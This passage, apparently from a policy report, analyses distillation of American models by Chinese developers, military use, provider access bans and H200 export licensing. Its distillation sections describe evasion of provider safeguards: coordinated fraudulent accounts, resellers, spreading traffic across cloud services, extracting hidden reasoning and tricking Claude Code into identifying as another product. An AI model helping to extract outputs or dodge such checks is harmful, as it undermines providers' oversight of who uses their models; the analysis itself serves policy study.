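A team's other resources also affect what it can do with a model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and GovAI, uses the term "asset gain" for the extra capability that comes from combining a model with resources its developer couldn't test it with, such as classified data, specialised equipment or government expertise. The paper cites research in which specialised data improved a model as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training compute would have.

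If a weapons laboratory holds data that valuable, it might get more by combining the data with a general or open-weight model than an outsider could get from Mythos. Blocking the laboratory's access to Mythos would then deny it less capability than a comparison of the models suggests. But the same data might also make Mythos far more useful to the laboratory, and blocking access would then deny it more. Goemans and colleagues say the gain is very hard to estimate because outsiders can't see the assets. Few organisations hold such assets, so the argument mainly concerns governments and gives little reason to fear novices using chatbots.

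Limited computing power can also hold people back, and AI can reduce how much they need even if they never use the restricted model. Anthropic had let Claude spend up to $10,000 per target on computing for protein design, more than most designers could afford. *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that one of the company's internal models then sped up more than 30 open-source biology programs by a factor of about four on average. If the whole design process sped up that much, $10,000 worth of computing would cost about $2,500.

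Anthropic released the faster code to everyone, for uses such as drug discovery. A designer still has to find out whether a protein works, and the company is co-sponsoring a competition that will pay for laboratory tests of more than 5,000 designs.

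## Chinese developers' use of American models

An AI developer can use a model's answers directly to train another model, whereas a biologist who gets a plan from a model still has to carry it out in a laboratory. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models' answers on a huge scale. The evidence that Chinese developers do this is strong, but the evidence about how much their own models gain is much weaker. Outside researchers mostly think that the practice helps a good deal but is not the main reason for Chinese progress.

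### How distillation works

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. Developers often use the technique on their own models. Google, for example, distils its cheap Gemini Flash models from larger ones, as Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, pointed out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. The main steps are similar in both:

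1. The developer writes prompts that call for the skill it wants, such as repairing software, and collects the teacher's answers. A typical dataset has about a million prompts, according to Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, and good prompts are often harder to get than good answers.
2. The developer removes wrong, repetitive or badly written answers. It can run the code, compare a result with a known solution, or ask a strong model to grade the work.
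3. The student trains on what is left, adjusting its parameters until it predicts the teacher's answers well. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning.
4. The student then practises on new problems and receives a reward when it solves them, which is called reinforcement learning. It has to learn from its own attempts, so the teacher's answers can't replace this stage.

A teacher model can still help with the last stage of training by writing practice tasks or grading attempts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, also describes developers using American models to clean the data for earlier stages.

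*The Distillation Game* (2026) compared training a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, on another model's step-by-step reasoning with training it only on questions and final answers. On school-level word problems, Llama-3.2-3B scored under 1% before training, 3% after training on final answers, and 52–55% after training on reasoning from one of three American models. The reasoning made much less difference on a harder mathematics test, where the model scored 12–16% with it and 11% with final answers alone.

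American developers usually hide a model's full reasoning for this reason, although distillers have found ways to extract some of it.

Larger student models learn more from their teacher. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares versions of Alibaba's Qwen model that were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. R1, the teacher, scored 97% on a mathematics test and 72% on graduate-level science questions. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 94% and 62%. One with 1.5 billion scored 84% in mathematics but 34% in science, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. A small student can therefore score close to its teacher on a narrow test while lacking most of its knowledge.

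Distillation does not give the student's developer the teacher's parameters, its training methods or the equipment for reinforcement learning. Toner told the Senate committee that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development but cannot be used to steal a whole model. The student doesn't necessarily acquire the teacher's safeguards either, because answers about data analysis contain few refusals to help with a weapon.

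### Harmless questions as training data

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of the kind of prompt distillers send, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. An office worker could send the same prompt. Anthropic becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

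This makes distillation the strongest case of know-how transfer. Blocking questions about weapons or hacking doesn't prevent the transfer, because the developer wants the skill shown in the answers and can get it from answers on ordinary subjects. The payroll programmer in the earlier illustration had to understand and remember what the model taught, whereas a student model can learn from millions of answers that nobody at the company has read, and the company can copy the student model at almost no cost.

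According to CNAS, other Chinese developers can also distil the skill from the first student model, so one company's breach can benefit companies that never contacted the American supplier. If the student model is open-weight, they can simply download it.

The practice also breaches Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, but the training happens on the customer's own computers, so the supplier can observe only who sends the requests, how many they send and what they ask for.

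### The September advisory

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, through millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The table summarises their account, with some details for Z.AI taken from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

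| Company | Period | Main abilities sought | Models improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Reasoning, legal work, writing, acting as an agent | R1, V3 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Software engineering, mathematics | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Software engineering, customer service, images | Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Reasoning, software engineering | M2 |
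| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Coding, acting as an agent | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Reasoning | Not specified |

The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. They said it made development significantly faster and cheaper, but gave no figure for the time or money saved. They also criticised the $5.6 million DeepSeek quoted for training V3 because it left out the true cost of distilled data.

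Adding the price of the data would barely change that figure. According to CNAS, Epoch AI estimates that the whole fine-tuning dataset for R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, contained 6.4 billion tokens. If DeepSeek had bought all of them at $15 per million, a typical price for a strong model's output, it would have paid about $96,000. The agencies have a better argument if they mean the American companies' spending on developing the teacher models, but DeepSeek didn't pay that cost.

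Liu Chang, a spokesman for China's embassy, rejected the accusations as a deliberate attack on the country's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies answered requests for comment. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but they did not accuse it of directing them.

### Dates that do not fit

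Some of the advisory's details can't be right as written. The agencies date R1 to early 2025 and say that DeepSeek used 12 American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But two of those models came out after that period, GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and most of the others are also newer than R1.

The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek updated both models during 2025. That would explain some of the dates, but no model could have been trained on outputs from GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 by the middle of that year. More likely, the agencies combined several campaigns into one list. The errors make the list poor evidence of which model's outputs were used to train which other model, though they don't show that DeepSeek is innocent.

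The agencies' claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 is also doubtful. Fable 5 came out only 37 days before Kimi K3, according to scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, and Anthropic had suspended access to it for 18 of those days because of the June order on foreign nationals. Moonshot therefore had less than three weeks to collect Fable 5's answers, train on them and finish the model. It could have added some answers late in training, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3.

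Moonshot's list of teacher models also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model. Anyone can run it without an OpenAI account, so its presence on a list of extracted models is weak evidence of unauthorised access.

### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic has published more precise numbers, though only for its own models. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that in June Anthropic told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 more between 22 April and 5 June. The last column of the table uses the assumption in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, that each exchange produced 10,000 to 25,000 tokens.

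| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 288–720 billion |

For comparison, Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped build, used a fine-tuning dataset of 20 billion tokens. Lambert considers DeepSeek's volume negligible but thinks the combined volume for MiniMax and Moonshot could have improved their models meaningfully. The developers may never have trained a student model on much of this output, because developers discard many answers and use others only for grading or cleaning data.

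Anthropic based its accusations on network addresses, account records and, for some of the traffic, details that matched particular employees. It says it is highly confident in the February attributions. None of the three companies had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba did not immediately comment on the June accusation.

In October the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, put the total at 44.8 million exchanges and roughly 49,000 accounts in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Both totals are sums of Anthropic's own figures, so they are not a second measurement. SCSP describes the figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with these companies and cites distillation as a reason for tighter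 chip controls.

More independent evidence comes from Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (November 2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found Chinese organisations using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to make up for their limited access to chips. This supports the claim that the practice is widespread, but a job advertisement for someone who can distil a model doesn't show how much distillation will improve the next model.

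### How much of China's progress it explains

Measuring the benefit directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders lack the model and both sets of data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers therefore have to rely on smaller experiments and what developers reveal about their methods.

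Epoch AI estimates that distillation may let a developer reach a given level of ability with several times less computing power, but it calls this a weak guess because the reduction varies greatly between benchmarks. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, and Epoch doubts that distillation can make up for a gap that large.

Distillation could make up for much of a tenfold gap in computing power. Ability tends to rise with each doubling of computing power, so counting doublings is a fairer way to measure the gap than subtracting one budget from the other. A tenfold gap is about 3.3 doublings. If distillation cuts the computing power a developer needs to a third, it makes up for 1.6 doublings, or nearly half the gap. If it cuts the need to a fifth, it closes 70% of the gap.

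Lambert thinks the benefit of distillation is shrinking as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final ability. Beren (2026) agrees in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that distilled data mainly provides a starting point. Both know distillation well but have some interest in defending it, since Lambert has used other developers' models to make training data and Beren's company, Zyphra, also distils.

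Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is a good example of progress that distillation explains poorly. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and gave it much more training after that stage, with more tasks and more computing power. A developer can't copy the systems needed to run that training by collecting answers. Lambert also offers several other reasons why Chinese models stay close to American ones:

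- Z.AI probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while American companies often spend months on testing.
- American data companies are reportedly selling Chinese developers practice environments for reinforcement learning, perhaps including ones that American laboratories use.
- Chinese developers concentrate on fewer uses and care somewhat more about public benchmarks.
- Z.AI has very skilled staff and close ties to Tsinghua University.

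These reasons don't rule out distillation, since a company may use answers from American models to prepare its own model for reinforcement learning, but they make it hard to accept that distillation is the core of all six companies' work. Toner considers it unlikely to be the main factor. Even the White House was more cautious in April than the three agencies were in September. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that distilled models don't match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

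The timing also fits poorly with the agencies' claim. SCSP used Epoch's index of general ability to compare the best American and Chinese models. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, and then grew to 9 by November 2025. By the agencies' account, only DeepSeek was distilling at the start of 2025, and at least three more companies were doing so by the end of the year. If distillation were the main cause of Chinese progress, one would expect the gap to have shrunk during 2025. But it might have grown even more without distillation, and some distillation before 2025 probably went undetected.

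CNAS reasonably argues that well-run companies would not make such an effort unless it was worthwhile. But at $15 per million tokens, the combined output that Lambert estimated for Moonshot and MiniMax would cost only $2 million to $6 million. The companies' behaviour suggests that they expected the data to be worth more than that, but it does not show that they depend on it.

### MiniMax and Claude Code

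According to the September advisory, MiniMax also used Claude Code in a more ordinary way, to write, analyse and improve code for MiniMax's own software. Even if MiniMax never trained a model on the results, its engineers could spend the time they saved on building models. The fungibility objection is mainly about this substitution of engineering time.

The agencies gave no figures for the hours saved. Suppose Claude Code doubled the speed of MiniMax's researchers, saving 50% of their time. If labour and computing power matter equally, as in the earlier calculation for a rival laboratory, research would go about 41% faster. But if the best tool MiniMax could legally use would have saved 40% of their time, Claude Code would make research only about 10% faster than that tool would. If MiniMax lost access, it would keep the software already written but lose the rest of this gain at once.

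The agencies say MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product, but they do not explain why. MiniMax may have wanted outputs it could train on without its own model later identifying itself as Claude. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes a test in which other models made this kind of mistake. Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. These answers suggest distillation but do not prove it, because a model can also pick up such phrases from chatbot conversations posted on the internet.

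Distillation may free computing power as well as labour. CNAS argues that when American servers generate the training data, Chinese developers can use their scarce chips for other work. The saving from generation alone is small. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter per token, so a model of R1's size, with 37 billion active parameters, would need about 3 × 10²² operations to produce 400 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of the 4 × 10²⁴ operations Epoch AI estimates R1's training took. Chips run less efficiently when they generate text, so the true share would be higher.

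Preparing data can take far more computing power than this, because developers generate and discard many drafts. Lambert's colleagues used millions of hours of processor time to make data for Olmo 3. Even so, Chinese developers are probably drawn to Claude mainly because it gives better answers than their own models would.

MiniMax's case involved all three routes, but they call for different remedies. The fraudulent accounts breached Anthropic's terms, and better identity checks could reduce such breaches. The engineering time MiniMax saved would have been just as useful if the company had been an approved customer. Transfer through outputs depends on how much the answers reveal, so a supplier can limit it by hiding the model's reasoning or selling only a finished product.

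### Military researchers

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, has used American models in this way too. In August, Reuters reported on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, most of which Cheung had identified in research for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. According to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*, Reuters checked that research and found about two dozen more cases linked to the military. Researchers had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train small models that they could run on their own computers.

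In one case, members of a PLA unit distilled GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarise computer code. They reported no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision between the smaller models' summaries and GPT-3.5's. Summarising code is a harmless task that any software company might want done. Once the unit had its own models, however, OpenAI could not monitor their use or switch them off.

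In another project, Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police collected eight answers from an OpenAI model for each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand. Researchers at the North University of China distilled Claude into a classifier that they proposed for monitoring social media.

These papers are good evidence that military researchers use the outputs of American models, but they describe small systems. Chinese journals often publish such work a year or two after the experiments, so most of it involved models from 2023 and 2024. Free open-weight models now do better than GPT-3.5, and the PLA would be little worse off today if it had never had access to that model. Secret projects may be more advanced than the published ones. Cheung concludes that distillation from Western models plays an important but not decisive role in Chinese AI.

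Cheung's evidence that researchers hide where their models came from is weaker. One cited paper is about planting hidden faults in models that several organisations train together, not about concealing that a model learned from Claude.

The PLA can also benefit indirectly by using Chinese companies' models. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied more than 9,000 PLA procurement requests from 2023 and 2024. According to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, the study found that the military was seeking AI for command, surveillance and targeting, including through DeepSeek's models. CNAS mentions a DeepSeek-based system involving a unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan. SCSP found documented state use of DeepSeek and Qwen, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot.

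Answers from American models contributed to these military uses only to the extent that they improved the Chinese models. Nobody has measured how much of DeepSeek's usefulness to a military unit comes from distillation, but if it were a tenth, preventing distillation would deny the unit about a tenth of the benefit.

### Limiting users instead of uses

Anthropic banned majority Chinese-owned organisations from using Claude in September 2025, partly in response to distillation. Chinese companies had been getting around its refusal to sell in China by buying access through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever it operates, so a subsidiary's promise about how it will use Claude offers little assurance.

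The rule changed the restriction from what the models could be used for to who could use them. This is sensible where any useful answer could become training data, because no list of forbidden subjects can prevent the transfer. It also stops a subsidiary that follows the limits on use from saving engineering time for its parent company. However, the rule also excludes customers with no interest in building models, such as a Chinese-owned logistics firm in Singapore.

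Resale weakens the rule. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to American models, including Claude and ChatGPT. They advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward requests through accounts registered abroad. Anthropic found one network that controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillers' requests with those of other customers. Many buyers may just want a better chatbot, and SCSP warns that using a reseller doesn't prove that someone is distilling.

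The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba began more than seven months after the ownership rule and was the largest Anthropic has reported, so the rule evidently didn't prevent large-scale extraction. It may still have made American models less useful to the distillers. Lambert thinks DeepSeek was very unlikely to have used Claude as a live grader in reinforcement learning, because its access was spread over so many accounts. A customer with an official account would not have that problem.

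Suppliers also see only part of the traffic. Customers can use Claude or GPT models through cloud companies such as Amazon, which promise not to share customers' prompts with the models' developers. According to CNAS, a distiller can spread its work across several of these services so that each company sees only a fragment. Sharing more information would help, but would give other customers less privacy.

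Suppliers have limited legal recourse. Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official, said that querying a model through an API is not exporting it (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*). A bill in Congress would extend export controls to some remote access. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute, argues that copyright and patent law fit distillation poorly, and it raises doubts about trade-secret law because distillers typically use only the model's outputs. Breach of contract is a clearer claim, but it is hard to enforce against a company in China that hid its identity.

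The three agencies also recommended that suppliers give suspected distillers less useful answers without telling them. This targets the transfer itself and could work even when the supplier can't identify the customer. But distillers' prompts resemble ordinary ones, so some honest customers would unknowingly get worse answers. The Next Web raised this objection, which is serious for anyone who relies on a model for medical or engineering work.

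Withholding a model from the public is more reliable. Anthropic told the senators that distillation could help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview, but it had given only about 50 organisations access to that model when the Alibaba campaign began. Alibaba's operators could learn from the Claude models sold to the public and would have had to develop any further abilities themselves. Lambert expects no leading developer to stop selling access to its models soon, because too much of its business depends on those sales.

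## Nvidia chips sold to China for civilian use

Chinese developers use American models' answers partly because they are short of chips. Since January 2026, the United States has been willing to license sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI models, on the condition that it is not used for the military. A company can meet this condition and still expand its military work by using the H200s for civilian customers and moving chips it already owns to military projects. This is the closest case so far to Posner's example of cash for Hamas. By late 2026, however, few H200s had reached mainland China, largely because Beijing was holding them back.

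### The terms of the January rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, used to presume that it would refuse licences for chips this powerful. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. It covers chips below set limits on processing performance and on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

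- total exports of the chip to China and Macau, measured by processing performance, will not exceed 50% of what US customers have received for use at home
- the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them
- an American laboratory with no stake in the sale will test every shipment
- the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons uses, and no military user will get remote access to them

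The promise about military use therefore comes from Nvidia or AMD, not from the Chinese buyer, even though the chipmakers don't run the data centres where the chips are used. The buyer describes its physical security and how it screens its customers. If it rents out computing power, it must also help the exporter list customers from China and several other countries.

The laboratory test confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the licence allows, but it does not check how they are used. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch.

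The rule also omits the best-known condition, a 25% fee for the US government that President Trump announced on 8 December 2025, according to legal commentary on JD Supra. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explains that the government collects the fee as a 25% import tariff. The chips are made in Taiwan and must enter the United States for testing before they go to China. Taxing them on entry may get around the Constitution's ban on taxing exports.

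One clause also covers models trained on the chips. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer won't pass on the weights of these models to anyone the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees. The buyer also may not give military users remote access to the models. Without this clause, a company could train a model on H200s and give it to the army. Read literally, the clause would also stop Alibaba from publishing a Qwen model trained on licensed H200s, since anyone could download it. But a model's weights don't show which chips produced them, so a breach would be hard to prove.

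### Approved, shipped and stored

CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s, 85% of them for use in the United States, which would put the cap at 850,000. With AMD's chips included, China could buy the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s, more than twice the roughly 390,000 H200 equivalents that CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026.

BIS approved nearly that many. It cleared 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to records released on 19 November (Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026)). Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. BIS granted the approvals between December 2025, before the rule took effect, and May 2026, and the records list them as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)).

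The number of refusals is unclear. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests for 3.4 million chips but does not explain what happened to the other 2.5 million. BIS may have refused them, or the applications may have been pending or withdrawn.

Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were negligible in July (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first chips in August. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips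 to China*, 2026).

Many of the chips stopped in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who put the stockpile at about 600,000 H200s. Another source said several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The stockpile figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because if the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the normal price. Either Nvidia recorded many of the sales in other quarters, or the stockpile is smaller than the sources believe.

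### Two pools of chips

Computing power is easy to substitute because most AI chips can run or train many different models. An operator can switch a chip from running a shopping assistant to analyzing satellite images by loading different software.

Suppose a Chinese company owns 10,000 domestic chips and uses 8,000 to run a chatbot and 2,000 for military work. It then buys 4,000 H200s for civilian use only, each as powerful as two domestic chips. The company runs the whole chatbot on the H200s and moves the 8,000 domestic chips to military work, which now has five times as much computing power as before. Using the H200s directly for military work would have added the same amount, so the limit on use did not reduce the military gain.

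The restriction worked better in the engineer-month example because engineers who changed departments had to leave the model behind. Here the supplier provides more of something the company already has, so the company can shift the full value to other uses.

The outcome changes if the H200 has a bigger advantage in one job than in the other. Say it does the work of *c* domestic chips in the permitted job and *m* in the forbidden one. Each H200 in permitted work releases *c* domestic chips. Used directly in forbidden work, it would have been worth *m*. When *m* is larger than *c*, the share withheld is

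1 − c/m.

The share withheld is zero when *m* is at most *c*. The table applies this to the 4,000 H200s and adds some other obstacles. It uses domestic chips as the unit for gains in military work. Except where stated, the company moves as much capacity as it can.

| Situation | Gain with limits | Gain without limits | Share withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| An H200 is worth two domestic chips in both jobs | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0% |
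| An H200 is worth two domestic chips for the chatbot and four for military work | 8,000 | 16,000 | 50% |
| The new military software runs only on Nvidia chips | 0 | Use of 4,000 H200s | 100% |
| Half of the chatbot's old chips are in a data centre that can't take military work | 4,000 | 8,000 | 50% |
| The company wants three-quarters of the new capacity for new chatbot customers | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0% |
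| The company already has more chips than it can use | 0 | 0 | Nothing to withhold |

A growing civilian business reduces the military gain without making the limit any more effective. The company in the fifth row would have given the military only a quarter of the new capacity even without the limit.

### How well Chinese chips can stand in

Chinese companies are unlikely to have many idle chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. CNAS also notes that Chinese AI companies call the chip shortage their critical bottleneck. If an H200 freed another chip for other work, someone would probably want to use that chip.

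Location is a more serious obstacle. Most of each company's licensed chips have to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that they were to stay in Hong Kong, which can't power them. An H200 sitting unused in a warehouse can't take over civilian work such as running chatbots, so it doesn't free other chips for other uses.

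Software matters most for training. Chinese chips have yet to match the H200, which is especially useful for training when combined with Nvidia's software. Chinese officials seem to recognize this. In July they reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should prioritize Chinese chips for inference (running finished models).

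This policy was unrelated to the American ban on military use, but it is close to the arrangement that would make the ban least effective. Suppose an H200 is worth four domestic chips in training and two in inference. A company that uses one for civilian training frees four domestic chips for other uses. If the army mainly wants to run models, those four chips are worth twice as much to it as the H200 would have been. They help the army less if it wants to train a large model of its own, because they lack the H200's advantage in training.

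### Civilian firms with military customers

CNAS considers the rule's safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. Once a chip is in China, one company can easily pass it on to another. Shell companies can also hide the real buyer. In late 2024, researchers found that Huawei had probably used a company called Sophgo to obtain nearly three million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Customer screening depends on companies like Alibaba turning away military users and reporting them to the Americans, but Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services.

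These are mostly risks of diversion. CNAS suggests making chips report their location, which could reveal an H200 that had moved to a military site, but not a domestic chip that had moved there because an H200 took over its civilian work. Similarly, inspectors in India can't trace the domestic uranium that imports free up for weapons.

The procurement figures CNAS cites are more relevant to substitution. A study by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that had won several AI-related contracts from the PLA were civilian firms reporting no state ownership. Such a firm can train its commercial models on H200s and use domestic chips for its military contracts, and Nvidia's certificate would still be true of the H200s.

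But the figure describes military contractors, not chip buyers. Three-quarters of the repeat contractors may be civilian firms even if only a tiny share of China's civilian firms work for the PLA. The figure also counts a small supplier of translation software the same as a company that builds targeting systems, so it doesn't show how much computing power the contracts use.

The approved buyers are a more direct source of concern. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though Inquisitr notes that some buyers were added only after BIS had approved their licences. In those cases, the Pentagon alleged military ties after the Commerce Department had accepted that the chips would have no military use. Both departments could be right, since a company can sell to the army and still keep its H200s out of that work. But such a company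 is especially likely to have military work that it could expand using other chips freed up by the H200s.

Case-by-case review might have caught this if officials had time for it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed staff to speed up the approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter.

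### The H20 and the line between running and developing models

An earlier dispute concerned a limit built into the chip. After the United States tightened its controls in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the new thresholds. By the measure BIS uses, the H20 has about 15% of the H200's processing performance but 83% of its memory bandwidth. Training a model takes a great deal of arithmetic, whereas the speed of inference, or running a trained model, often depends on how fast the chip can read the model's parameters from memory. The H20 was therefore poor at training and good at inference. Supporters of selling it could argue that it would help Chinese companies serve customers without helping them much to develop better models.

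The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then agreed in July to let them resume. By then, new training methods had weakened the distinction between training and inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at each problem, which is inference done to train the model. Developers also use inference to produce and check training data.

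Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 H200s for reinforcement learning, which spend 75% of their time writing attempts and 25% adjusting the model. If other chips write the attempts, the H200s can adjust the model full-time, and the laboratory trains four times as fast. Keeping up with them requires the writing capacity of 3,000 H200s, which 3,600 H20s can supply if writing speed depends only on memory bandwidth. The H20 can therefore contribute a lot to training even though it is weak at training itself.

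The distinction remains, because the laboratory still needs strong chips for the adjustment. A buyer with only H20s would gain much less. But a seller can't assume that a buyer who also owns stronger chips will use inference chips only for chatbots.

The January rule dropped the distinction by allowing the H200, which is good at both jobs. The distinction may still matter for weaker chips. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules. The orders were worth more than $35 billion at list price.

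### The case for selling

Supporters of sales, including the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that has criticised broad chip controls, are more concerned with who supplies the Chinese market. Developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, which gives the United States some leverage over them. Sales also fund American research, and a Chinese company that buys an H200 may not buy from Huawei, leaving Huawei less to spend on its next chip. Kessler made a similar case in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement, which says that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

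This argument can hold even if the ban on military use fails completely. If the H200s only replaced Huawei chips that companies would otherwise have bought, China would gain no computing power, and Huawei would have less money.

Nvidia's chips are unlikely to take the place of Huawei's, at least for now. One of the estimates CNAS used assumes that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, each H200 sold to China adds to the country's total without reducing Huawei's revenue. The high prices for H200 servers also suggest that buyers want more chips from every supplier. The argument that Nvidia's chips would displace Huawei's would be stronger if Huawei had unsold stock.

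Chinese officials evidently agree that dependence on Nvidia is a danger, since they keep out chips that their own companies want. That supports one part of the case, but the restrictions weaken another part, because officials can admit H200s for the work that domestic chips do badly and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei. CNAS thinks Beijing's vagueness about what it will allow helps it do this, and lets it cut off American imports once it no longer needs them. James judged in August that the H200 had arrived too late for Nvidia to win back the market.

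Sales to China may also leave fewer chips for American buyers. The H200 needs the same TSMC production process and packaging as Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, so factory capacity is fungible between the two. TSMC's chief executive had said that advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. CNAS therefore doubts that any exporter could honestly certify that its Chinese orders don't reduce the supply for American customers.

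### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company can also rent computing power from a data centre abroad. The operator keeps the chips, so it can record who uses them and for how long, and can cut a customer off, which a seller cannot do after delivery.

Renting does not prevent substitution. If the company in the earlier example ran its chatbot on 4,000 rented H200s in Malaysia, it would free the same 8,000 domestic chips for military work, and the operator would see only a chatbot. But unlike a seller, the operator could take back the added computing power by ending the contract. The company would then have to return the domestic chips to the chatbot or cut service to its customers, though it would keep any military models it had already trained.

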